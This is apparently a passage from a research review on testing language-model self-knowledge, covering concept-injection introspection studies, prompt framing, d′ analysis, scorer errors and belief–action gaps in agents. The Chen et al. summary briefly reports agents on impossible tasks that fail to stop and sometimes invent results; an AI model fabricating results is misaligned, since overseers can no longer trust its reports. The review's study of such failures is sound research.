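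A model can sometimes work out which of several options fits a definition without having stored the word. Xia and colleagues studied words that models fail to produce from a definition, and gave the models four options for each. In English, the models recognized about 11 of these words for every one they didn't. To check whether the models were inferring the answer, the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well. Models chose this substitute 29–41% of the time in English, where random guessing would give 25%. When the right word was available, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute, so inference explains only some of the recognition. A model choosing its maker from four companies could likewise guess the most famous AI developer.

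Both studies show that a model can hold information it doesn't readily produce. But they concern general facts, such as manufacturers and word meanings, so they don't show how often this happens with facts about the model itself. A developer may have trained a chatbot on its name far more thoroughly than on who makes a Volvo bus, but few developers train a model on which problems it can solve. The gap between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information the model can use could therefore be small for its name and large for its abilities.

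### Self-knowledge that a model never expresses

A model that would name its maker if asked knows who made it, even if nobody ever asks. More generally, a model has a piece of self-knowledge if it could use the fact under some reasonable conditions.

A model might fail the French-or-English task but pass when the developer rewrites the rule in shorter sentences. If it passes reliably and the new wording gives no clue to the answer, it already had the self-knowledge when it failed. A hint is different from a rewording because it supplies information about the answer. "Your maker's name begins with A" rules out most of the possible answers, and a model could combine it with general knowledge of AI companies to find the right one. Xia and colleagues, who used first-letter cues, tested how far a cue alone could lead a model by also supplying the first letter of a different real word that fitted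 the definition less well. The models sometimes produced that word, but they produced the right word two to three times as often when they had its first letter.

A model that passes only after further training is harder to classify, since training can teach the fact as well as how to express it. If the training examples never mentioned the model's maker, directly or indirectly, passing suggests that the model already had the fact. Otherwise, passing shows only that the model has the fact now.

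If an external classifier can read a fact about a model from the model's internal activity, but no prompt gets the model to use that fact, then the model doesn't have that self-knowledge. Similarly, a laboratory can read a person's blood type from a drop of blood whether or not the person knows it. The conclusion about the model would change if researchers found reasonable conditions under which the model itself used the information.

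Xia and colleagues give a real example of something close to a self-fact, namely whether a model can name a given word. A probe could predict this better than chance before the model wrote anything, while the models' own confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, were no better than chance. But a predictor based only on how the other five models had done on the same word beat every probe. The probes may therefore have been detecting that the word was hard for any model, rather than self-knowledge that a particular model couldn't express.

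### Naming the interfering factor

The claim that a model has a hidden competence is unfalsifiable if its defenders can blame a new obstacle after every failure. To avoid this, they have to name the interfering factor and predict, before testing, how the model will perform without it.

Xia and colleagues tested whether models sometimes fail to retrieve words they have stored. If so, giving the correct first letter should help and giving a wrong one shouldn't. In English, the correct letter raised the success rate by about 50 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it from 11.2% to 4.8%. When they repeated the procedure on 300 facts that didn't involve naming words, the cue recovered only 2.0% of the answers. So there is little evidence for this kind of blocked access outside vocabulary.

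A dispute over analogies shows how to test the claim that a model failed a task for a reason other than lacking the ability being tested. Language models could solve puzzles that involve shifting letters along the alphabet, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack general analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues attributed the drop to the need to count positions in the new alphabet, which models did poorly without a tool such as a program that runs code. If counting is the obstacle, a model with such a tool should do much better, and a score that stays low would be evidence against that explanation.

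Sometimes the proposed obstacles do not explain a failure. In an experiment Firestone describes, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Because they could handle similar images and give similar answers for the other relations, trouble with the images or the answers probably does not explain the failure. Firestone accepts it as a deep difference from human vision.

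The same method works for facts about the model itself. Suppose a model fails the French-or-English task, and a researcher gives a 40% chance to ignorance of the maker, 20% to trouble with the answer format, 20% to a trained refusal and 20% to some obstacle nobody has thought of. Assume for simplicity that only one explanation is true and that a model that knows its maker always passes once the obstacle is removed. The researcher changes the format and the model still fails. This rules out the format and raises the probability of ignorance to 40 ÷ 80, or 50%. The model also fails a version that avoids the refusal, which raises the probability of ignorance to 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%.

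The probability that an unknown obstacle caused the failure has risen from 20% to 33%, although nobody has tested this explanation. Failures on a wide range of prompts can lower that probability, but nobody can test the explanation directly until someone specifies the obstacle.

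## Wording, framing and answer format

A model that knows its maker may pass the French-or-English task under one wording and fail it under another. This can happen for at least three reasons.

A model may fail a task because the prompt describes it unclearly or misleadingly. If one company trained a model and a second company fine-tuned it and now sells it, "If company X made you" can reasonably be read in two ways, and the model may pick the one the tester didn't intend. The prompt may also leave out context, so that the question seems absurd. A model asked out of the blue whether it notices anything odd in its own processing may say "no" because that is the ordinary answer. Or the model may be unable to answer in the required form, or the scorer may be unable to read the form the model used.

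A clearer rule should help with the first problem, and background information should help with the second. A tester can find a scorer's mistakes by rereading the saved replies, without running the model again.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

Some of the most detailed evidence on framing comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which planted concepts in Claude models and asked whether they noticed. Lindsey recorded the numbers a model computes when someone asks it about, say, dust, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference while the model was processing something unrelated. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no planted concept, none of the released models reported one.

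In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. As a model reads a conversation, it stores its processing of earlier text for later use. The researchers injected a concept only while the model was processing the first exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance, then switched the injection off and asked the model about it. The transcript was the same with and without an injection, so the model couldn't work out the answer from the text.

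This tests whether a model can report an internal state. The prompt asks about the state directly and no further action depends on it, so this is not a self-fact task. But it shows how much the answer to a single question can depend on the surrounding text.

The researchers described the situation in four ways:

- The direct framing correctly told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its neural activity, and asked whether it detected one.
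- The false framing told it that they had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept.
- The vague framing told it only that they could make a concept more salient, and asked whether any concept seemed salient now.
- The poetic framing asked whether anything was "echoing".

They combined each framing with six options for background reading. One option was no document. Another was a document that explained how a model could in principle access its earlier processing and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The other four were a history of introspection in human psychology, a poetic text about attention, meaningless Latin filler, and a cheerful piece about gardening. The gardening piece copied the tone of the introspection document, including an opening that assured the model it had been wrongly told it couldn't grow vegetables on a small balcony.

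The researchers started the model's reply with the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". This prevented most format errors and detected changes too small to see in a few hundred written replies.

Under the direct framing with no document, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone reading the model's replies would have concluded that it detected nothing. With the document on introspection, the probability rose to 39.9% on injected trials but only to 0.8% on the others.

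### Hits, false alarms and d′

A prompt may raise the rate of "yes" answers by drawing out more knowledge or just by encouraging the model to say "yes". To tell these apart, researchers compare the hit rate, which is the share of trials with an injection on which the model says "yes", with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of trials without an injection on which it says "yes".

The measure d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

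d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula assumes that each trial produces some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the model says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but doesn't change d′, which rises only when the gap between the evidence on the two kinds of trial widens. The formula also assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of a language model.

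Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reported average probabilities, not counts of answers, but treating the probabilities as rates illustrates the point. With no document:

d′ = z(0.003) − z(0.002) ≈ −2.75 − (−2.88) = 0.13

With the document on introspection:

d′ = z(0.399) − z(0.008) ≈ −0.26 − (−2.41) = 2.15

The first figure is imprecise because rounding in the two probabilities could put it anywhere from 0 to about 0.27. The second could be off by only a few hundredths. If the document had only made "yes" more likely and left d′ at 0.13, a hit rate of 39.9% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 35%. The actual false-alarm rate was 0.8%, so the better prompt did more than make "yes" more likely.

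Even with that prompt, one "no" would be weak evidence that the model had no access to the injection. If a model without access answered "yes" at the false-alarm rate, it would answer "no" on 99.2% of injected trials, compared with 60.1% for Qwen. The likelihood ratio is about 1.65, which raises the probability of no access from 50% to 62%. With no document, the ratio is about 1.001, so a "no" provides almost no evidence.

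The French-or-English task can use the same measure if the tester varies the company named in the rule. A hit is a French reply when the prompt names the real maker, and a false alarm is a French reply when it names another company. A model that replies in French on 30% of the trials that name its maker and 2% of the others fails most of the trials where French is correct. Its d′ is still about 1.5, which would be hard to explain if it had no information about its maker. The tester would need to check that the name itself doesn't prompt French, as "Mistral" might because the company is based in Paris.

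### Which framings helped

The four framings and six reading options make 24 prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared them by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers. Guessing gives 50%. The plain direct prompt scored 50.1% and the best prompt scored 84%, though the highest of 24 scores may be partly due to luck.

With the document on introspection, the false framing scored 84% and the direct framing 70%, so describing the injection accurately was not what mattered. The vague framing scored 68% with no document and 72–84% with one, doing best with the Latin filler. Under the direct framing, no document except the one on introspection scored above 57%, so neither a cheerful tone nor the general topic of introspection explains the improvement there. The poetic document worsened the results. Under the direct framing, it raised the probability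 of "yes" without an injection to 47%, and injecting a concept then lowered that probability.

Missing context is a reasonable explanation for the results under the direct framing, where a document explaining that introspection is possible helped most. It can't explain why nonsense Latin helped under the vague framing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that talk of manipulating a model's internals may trigger a trained denial, or that "what seems prominent now" is a more natural question for a model than "what did someone do to my activations", but they tested neither idea. The vague question may also be easier simply because a model could report an injected concept that has become salient without detecting an intervention.

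The information was present inside Qwen whether or not its answer reported it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows what word a model would favor if its processing stopped at a given layer. Qwen has 64 layers, and the injection covered layers 21 to 42. A difference between injected and ordinary trials appeared at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injected trials. It dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, for unknown reasons.

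The researchers also gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, asked which one they had injected, and read the answer at layer 62. Under the direct framing, the document on introspection raised the information the answer carried about the concept from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17. Bias complicates these answers too. With that prompt, the answer was "programming" in 99.7% of the cases where that concept was injected, but also in 43% of cases overall. When "love" was injected, it was the answer only 39% of the time, but that was still eight times its average rate.

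A prompt that helps one model can hurt another. The researchers repeated the experiment on two larger models, with fewer runs. Under the direct framing, the document on introspection raised Qwen2.5-72B's balanced accuracy from 55% to 88.6%. It lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the false-alarm rate reached 97%. Llama's final balanced accuracy and false-alarm rate imply a hit rate of about 73%.

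| Model and prompt (direct framing) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 |
| Qwen-32B, document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 |
| Llama-70B, document on introspection | about 73% | 97% | about −1.3 |

Llama said "yes" to nearly everything, and slightly less often when there was something to detect, so its result would look like the best of the three if only hits were counted. A tester who had tried only this prompt would have missed an ability that the plainer prompt revealed.

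Not every model is so sensitive to wording. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared seven versions of the prompt on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B and found roughly consistent detection, although one version with a structured format suppressed it in Gemma but not in the larger Qwen model. When Lindsey let Claude Opus 4.1 talk about any concept it liked after answering "no", the detection rate was 18%, close to the usual 20%. Leaving out the explanation of the experiment had a larger effect. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

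### Questions that should not have moved

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked this with questions unrelated to introspection. Under the direct framing, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. When they injected random noise of the same strength instead of a concept, the probability of "yes" on the introspection question changed by an average of 0.24 points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for real concepts.

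A third group of questions, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", had a correct answer of "no" that the model often got wrong. Injecting a concept shifted the answers to these questions by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they shifted more than the answer to the question about injection did. Under the direct framing, the injection question still had the larger maximum shift, at 39.1 points. Part of the effect may therefore be a general push toward "yes" when the model is unsure, which the plain factual questions couldn't have revealed.

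Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls that resembled the real question more closely. They asked Qwen3-235B whether another model had received an injection, and at many layers it answered "yes" as often as it did about itself. They then focused on settings where this didn't happen. In one such setting, the model still answered "yes" in 29% of coherent replies when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" to the real question more often than to any of these control questions, so some detection remained after the controls.

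Changing the form of the question can remove the problem. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) first asked Llama 3.1 8B a yes-or-no question about whether it had detected an injected thought. After an adjustment for the model's tendency to answer "no", its accuracy reached 97.3% at the best setting. But the injection pushed the model toward "yes" about as much on factual questions whose answer was "no" (3.22 units, against 3.19 for the question about injection), so there was no sign of detection beyond this general push.

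They next injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. A push toward "yes" doesn't help the model choose a sentence, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model was right up to 88% of the time, but only when the injection was in the early layers. This is good evidence that the model can locate such injections, an ability related to the one that the yes-or-no test had seemed to show but couldn't establish.

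### Answers a model cannot produce

Multiple-choice questions add a task demand because the model has to connect an answer with a letter. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested 15 base models on science questions such as what the Earth's core is mostly made of. In one format, the model was given four labeled options and had to answer with a letter. In the other, it was given only the question, and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as continuations.

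On the harder set of science questions, the eight weakest models did about as well as random guessing when they had to give a letter. When the researchers compared continuations, the same models favored the right answer more often than chance. Gu and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. On a broad test called MMLU, its letter answers stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), while comparing continuations already gave a useful signal.

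Comparing continuations isn't always fairer. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on the harder science questions with letters and only 69.0% without them. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that the better format depends on the task. Averaged over 22 models, accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short scene, was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with continuations. On MMLU it was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with continuations. Many exam questions begin "Which of the following", which makes little sense when the prompt omits the options. Including up to ten worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps but often didn't close them.

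Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the better score. *Global PIQA (2025)*, a test of everyday physical reasoning in more than 100 languages, compares continuations for base models and uses written replies for models trained to follow instructions.

### Answers a scorer cannot read

Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, asked ten open models questions in English and Bengali and told them to reply in the form "Correct Answer: [option]". A strict scorer gave credit only if the reply, after some tidying, began with the expected answer. Under this rule, Mistral 7B scored 4.8% on an English science test, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored 67.8% when a second language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the right answer. About 91% of Mistral's replies did not begin with any valid option.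 In an earlier draft, Bhowmik and colleagues had concluded that the model was consistently weak, but they withdrew that claim.

The strict rule lowered scores most for models that write out their reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1 70B averaged 45.8% in English under the strict rule and 93.5% under the judge, the highest English score of the ten models. The judge also made mistakes. On HellaSwag, it gave seven models between 35% and 42%, while the strict rule gave them between 58% and 91%. It may have rejected bare letters because they didn't look like the full endings in the answer key.

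*Inference for Reasoning Models (2026)* applied three scoring rules to the same replies to math problems. A strict rule that looked for a marker before the answer counted 1,159 correct. Taking the last number in each reply gave 1,192, because some replies continued past the marker. A looser search for anything resembling a final answer gave 720, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

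These errors don't affect all models equally. *BERT-as-a-Judge (2026)* reports that on a science test, a pattern-matching scorer couldn't parse 97.6% of the replies from the smallest EuroLLM model, but parsed every reply from the 9-billion-parameter version. A researcher who saw only the scores might think the ability appears somewhere between the two sizes. For Apertus 70B, the share of replies the scorer couldn't parse rose from 0.1% on the science test to 21.2% on a set of graduate-level questions, so these failures can also make hard questions look harder than they are.

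### Scoring the French-or-English task

A strict scorer will fail a French reply that opens in English with "Company X made me, so I'll answer in French," even though that opening states the fact the task was meant to test.

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs (2024)* passes a reply only if every line is in the requested language, since a single stray line can spoil it for the reader. This rule suits a test of whether a model stays in a language, but in a test of self-knowledge it makes a lapse in style look like ignorance. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher (2026)* describes a related failure, in which a model told to answer in another language defaults to English. A model could therefore correctly choose French and still drift back to English.

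Suppose French is the correct language in 100 trials, and the model writes 50 replies entirely in French, 30 in French after one line of English, and 20 entirely in English. The model scores 50% if every line must be in French and 80% if only the main language of the reply counts. If the scored text includes an English reasoning trace, even the 50 replies entirely in French may fail.

Accepting any reply that contains some French would create the opposite error, because an English recipe might mention *œufs à la coque*. Very short replies can be impossible to classify, such as "10 minutes", which is the same in both languages. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation (2026)*, human reviewers were told to mark the language of such replies as unclear and to record language separately from correctness. A tester of the French-or-English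 task could likewise record which language the model chose, whether it kept to that language, and whether it mentioned its maker. The 30 replies with an English first line would then count as correct choices with a format error.

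## Distraction, missing working steps and failure to act on what is known

A model that knows its maker and understands the French-or-English rule may still reply in English. A long document in the prompt may distract it from the rule. It may also choose wrongly because, without a reasoning trace, it has to pick a language before it writes anything else. Or it may fail to act on what it knows, replying in English even though, if asked separately, it would say that company X made it and that the rule calls for French.

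Testers can often tell these causes apart by checking which change helps. Removing the document should fix a failure caused by distraction, and allowing a reasoning trace should fix one caused by missing working steps. If the model answers questions about the fact and the rule correctly but keeps choosing the wrong language, it is probably failing to act on what it knows. The causes overlap, since a trace may also help a model ignore a long document.

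### A game about who knows what

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Christopher Ackerman presents a game he designed that helps to separate these causes. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. A short story describes how the players move objects between a bag, a box and a basket, and who enters or leaves the room. Players in the room see everything that happens there, while players outside learn only who comes and goes. At the end of the story, one player is chosen to say what is in one of the containers, and a right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model makes one move. It can ask another player what a container holds or tell another player, either of which carries a half-point penalty, or it can pass without penalty.

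In one scenario, all four players are in the room when C puts an apple in the box. A later leaves, and the players learn that A will be asked what is in the box. A saw the apple go in, but the other three are still inside and any of them could have moved it, so the correct action is to ask B. If A had stayed, the correct action would be to pass, because A would already know the answer.

The self-knowledge task mixes scenarios of these two kinds. Other tasks test whether the model can tell what its teammate knows, or whether it avoids helping an opponent. Ackerman balanced each task so that always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%.

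Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 by seven providers, and ran reasoning models both with and without reasoning traces. Each model played each of the 26 scenarios ten times, with different objects and containers. Ten people, recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, played each scenario once and did well on every task. Ackerman suspects they were brighter and more attentive than average, and uses their results only to show that the game is clear and playable.

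Without a reasoning trace, no model did notably better than chance on the self-knowledge task, and newer models did no better than older ones, but the best recent models matched the human players at judging what a teammate knew. With a trace, several recent models reached human level on the self-knowledge task too. In the apple scenario, GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to answer at once. When it could write a trace, it worked out that the others might have moved things after A left, and it asked B.

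### Could the models follow the game?

Perhaps the models without traces couldn't handle the rules. To check, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew for seven of the more capable ones. In the apple scenario, the list would include the fact that the box held an apple when A left, and a reminder that things can happen while A is away. The rules, actions and points stayed the same. The average self-knowledge score rose from 53.2% to 91.9%. Six of the seven models got every scenario right, but DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60.0% to 43.3%.

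A second control, given to six models, kept the stories but replaced the choice of action with a question that had a one-word answer, such as whether the model knew for certain what the box currently contained.

| Whose knowledge matters | Choosing an action from the story | Choosing an action from the list | Answering a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
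| The teammate's | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |

The list shows that six of the models could follow the rules and pick the right action once they had the relevant facts. The yes-or-no questions show that most of the trouble arose before the models chose an action, since models that judged their teammate's knowledge almost perfectly still judged their own poorly. Gemini 3 Flash was a partial exception. It answered 77.5% of the questions about its own knowledge correctly but scored only 50.0% when it had to act, so it seems to have had some information that it didn't use.

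Distraction doesn't explain the results well either. Ackerman lengthened the stories by adding events that didn't change who knew what, and this had little effect on models without traces. Across 22 such models, the average score for judging the teammate's knowledge was 68.1% on the original stories and 70.2% on the longer ones. Scores on the tasks about others did fall when the stories contained more changes of knowledge, such as a teammate's belief becoming false and then true again. However, the models without traces were already near chance on the self-knowledge task, so extra events could hardly have lowered those scores. Models with traces were more easily distracted, because the additional text gave them "opportunities to talk themselves into confusion".

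Ackerman concludes that the game exposes a real deficit and that complexity or unclear instructions can't explain the failures. For the stronger models, the evidence supports this. But the points leave some room for doubt about individual failures. Asking B guarantees a net half point, provided B answers truthfully, whereas passing earns a full point if the apple is still in the box:

expected points from asking = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

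expected points from passing = probability that the apple hasn't moved

The rules don't give that probability. A model that recognizes its own ignorance but thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody touched the apple should expect 0.8 points from passing, and the scorer will mark that choice wrong. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 reasons much like this. It acknowledges that someone could have moved the object, decides that this probably didn't happen, and passes to save half a point. In another trace, it assumes that nothing changed because the story mentions no change. Both traces get the same mark, though the model recognizes the player's ignorance only in the first.

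The half-point penalty for asking can't explain most of the failures, however. The yes-or-no question carried no penalty, and most models still did badly on it. With the list, six models asked whenever they should have, even though asking still lost them half a point. The reminder that things can happen may have made the models more suspicious, but it also gave them the thought they had been missing.

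The seven weakest models still available failed differently. They answered a comprehension question about the scenarios almost perfectly, but the list raised their average self-knowledge score only from 39.3% to 48.9%. When Ackerman asked them directly about their own knowledge, they scored 73.8%, better than the stronger models. So their main difficulty seems to be turning a known fact into the right move. A score near 50% on the original game can mean that a strong model hasn't worked out what it doesn't know, or that a weak model can't use that information.

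Models' success with traces also limits what their failures without traces show about self-knowledge. The model can't have already stored the fact that A missed what happened to the apple, because the fact comes from a story it has just read. A model that gets the fact right with a trace and wrong without one can work it out under some conditions. Allowing a trace is a reasonable condition, so the failure without one doesn't show that the model can't work the fact out. Ackerman does not claim that models are inherently unable to represent their own knowledge without a trace.

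The fact is also unusual because it concerns what the model's character in a game has missed. A model could fail all of these scenarios and still know who made it, which problems it can solve and what it wrote a minute ago.

### Acting on confidence

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models on a fact about themselves, whether they can answer a particular question. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or hands it to a teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. The prompt includes the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. A model that can tell what it doesn't know should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

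Ackerman compared the models' choices with their earlier answers to the same questions in an ordinary test. The measure was a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two things go together once other influences are removed. The influences removed here were visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length. Many models tended to answer the questions they had got right before, but the strongest correlation was only 0.3.

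A low figure could mean that a model ignores its confidence, or that its confidence poorly predicts whether it is right. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the possible answers in the earlier test. An even spread suggests uncertainty whether or not the answer was correct. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on this measure, so models were using an internal signal of confidence, but only to a limited extent.

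Several things may have kept the figure down:

- Some models were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record.
- When models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they had given in the earlier test, so their confidence may have changed too.
- Some models relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

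Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players would have been alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on the other.

Part of the gap may also come from how researchers measure confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that internal signals related to confidence help determine whether a model declines to answer. It describes the confidence measures researchers can observe as noisy, partial readings of those signals. If so, a model could be acting on its confidence more consistently than the Delegate Game can detect.

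In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to know what it would have answered and avoid it. In the control prompts, Ackerman told the model only that its response had been lost. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Grok 3 gave the clearest sign of having information it didn't use. When it delegated factual questions in the first game, it sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given, and this often matched its earlier answer. Yet on the same set of questions, it changed its answers no more often when asked for a different answer than when given the control prompt.

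Giving a model the relevant fact about itself doesn't always help. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, gave 16 models tasks with parts that drew on subjects they were relatively bad at. The models often attempted these parts without help and got them wrong. Showing them their own past scores by subject made no significant difference. An outside program that used the scores to force a model to get help reduced the share of such failures from 60.0% to 14.3%. That drop is evidence that the program is useful, but not of any ability in the models, because the program made the decision for them. The scores' failure to help when shown to the models suggests that ignorance of their weak subjects wasn't the main obstacle. However, many of the 16 models were old or small, and stronger ones might make better use of the scores.

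### Reading the facts and choosing the wrong action

Researchers have found similar gaps in agents, which have to keep track of what has happened so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives three possible explanations for a gap between what a model can state about other minds and how it acts. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the information without connecting it to its choice of action. According to the textbook, models improve when prompted to think about the other player first, which favors the second explanation.

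*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied 17 fast systems that choose an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and used the reasoning model GPT-6.1 for comparison. In 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, coding and other settings, the researchers asked for the next action and, in separate questions, for facts such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had worked. The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73–85% of the situations where they chose a wrong action.

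That range partly reflects how seldom good systems get the facts wrong. Gemma-4-31B answered every factual question correctly in 88.8% of situations. If its reading of the facts had no bearing on its actions, about 88.8% of its wrong actions would fall in those situations, but 80.9% did. Gemma chose the right action 82.8% of the time when it had all the facts right and 67.8% of the time when it didn't, so reading the facts correctly helped, but it still chose wrongly in about one in six of the situations it had read correctly.

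Those errors might have been due to a fact the researchers didn't ask about. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which four facts fully determined the action. The system had to go through an ordered list of rules and apply the first one whose condition was true. They also included true but irrelevant facts, each of which suggested a wrong action. The table gives the share of correct actions for three systems that read the relevant facts almost perfectly.

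| System | Full history | History plus irrelevant facts | History plus relevant facts | Facts without the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 75.1% | 97.4% | 100% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 75.7% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 70.5% | 96.7% | 99.4% |

JEV could find the facts in the history and apply the rules to a list of facts, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. When the researchers added JEV's own earlier answers to the prompt, its score rose to 96.8%. Because they added no outside information, this improvement is strong evidence that JEV already had access to what it needed. A person trying to keep several scattered facts in mind might solve the same problem by writing them down.

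Another system, Clef, made similar mistakes mainly because of distraction. Removing irrelevant facts from the history raised Clef's score by 33 points, to 92.4%, but raised JEV's by only 7.8 points. GPT-6.1, which could reason before answering, scored 92.8%, and in most of its 86 errors it got at least one of the relevant facts wrong. Three systems can therefore fail the same task because one can't combine the facts in a single step, another follows irrelevant facts, and the third misreads something.

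In the more realistic situations, adding correct facts helped much less, raising scores by at most about 7 points for all but two systems. The systems often lacked a plan. In household tasks, a list of relevant facts raised JEV's score by 5.3 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised the score by 16.3. Correct facts could also be a distraction. In situations where the agent had seen one object it needed but not another, adding the facts, including a list of places it hadn't searched, cut Gemma's score from 65.9% to 34.1%, because the list prompted it to keep searching when it should have fetched the object it had already found. Adding a self-fact to a prompt could likewise distract a model from the rule that makes the fact relevant.

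Slow, capable agents can also recognize a problem and then fail to respond to it properly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.5 agent impossible tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but in only 26 did it also stop in the prescribed way, give the correct reason and avoid inventing a result. Because the standard had several requirements, the other 28 cases aren't all failures to act on what it knew. The researchers then searched for better prompts and control software without retraining the model. The score rose from 42.2% to 60.9% on the customer-service tasks used for the search, but stayed at 25.0% on new ones.

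The facts in these agent studies mostly concern the agent's surroundings or its task, not its own name or abilities.

### Measuring the gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how far a model's choices depart from the information inside it. They had gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The data covered 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions. A probe read the model's internal activity and estimated how likely the model was to "believe" that it was in each square. A second method used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each square. The researchers then compared the move it made with the best available one:

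belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

Suppose the probe gives an 80% probability to a square where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and 20% to a square where those values are reversed. The expected value is 0.8 for moving right and 0.2 for moving up, so if the model moves up, the gap is 0.6.

The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. Clearer information about its position doesn't explain the improvement, since the probe found the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% after. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on its information, or at least brought its moves closer to the values the researchers inferred. But those values are a weak basis for the measurement. They correctly predicted the model's moves in new squares only 29.2% of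 the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, when guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time.

A simpler observation doesn't depend on inferred values. In three cases where the model tried to walk into a wall, Okcu and colleagues asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, and it correctly answered yes. They chose these cases because they were failures, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. The separate question may also have brought out information that the model didn't use in its original decision.

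The same caution applies to information that a probe finds. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a classifier using Qwen 2.5 7B's internal activity could separate dangerous from harmless medical cases almost perfectly, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the dangerous ones.

Okcu and colleagues tested what influences the model's moves by changing its internal activity and its reasoning text. They could predict from some of this activity how settled the model was on a move, but pushing that activity toward a particular move produced the move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size. Adding one sentence to the reasoning text, asserting that the model's second choice was correct, was much more effective. It changed the preferred move every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of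 cases when that probability was at least 95%.

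## Refusal, caution and competing aims

A model may know its maker and understand the French-or-English rule, yet still not reply in French because its training or other instructions weigh against it. This can happen in several ways:

- Refusal. The model declines the task, for instance by replying that it doesn't discuss its origins.
- Trained denial. Post-training has taught the model a stock statement about itself, such as "I have no preferences", which it gives whether or not the statement is true. A model trained to say that it can't know who made it would probably reply in English.
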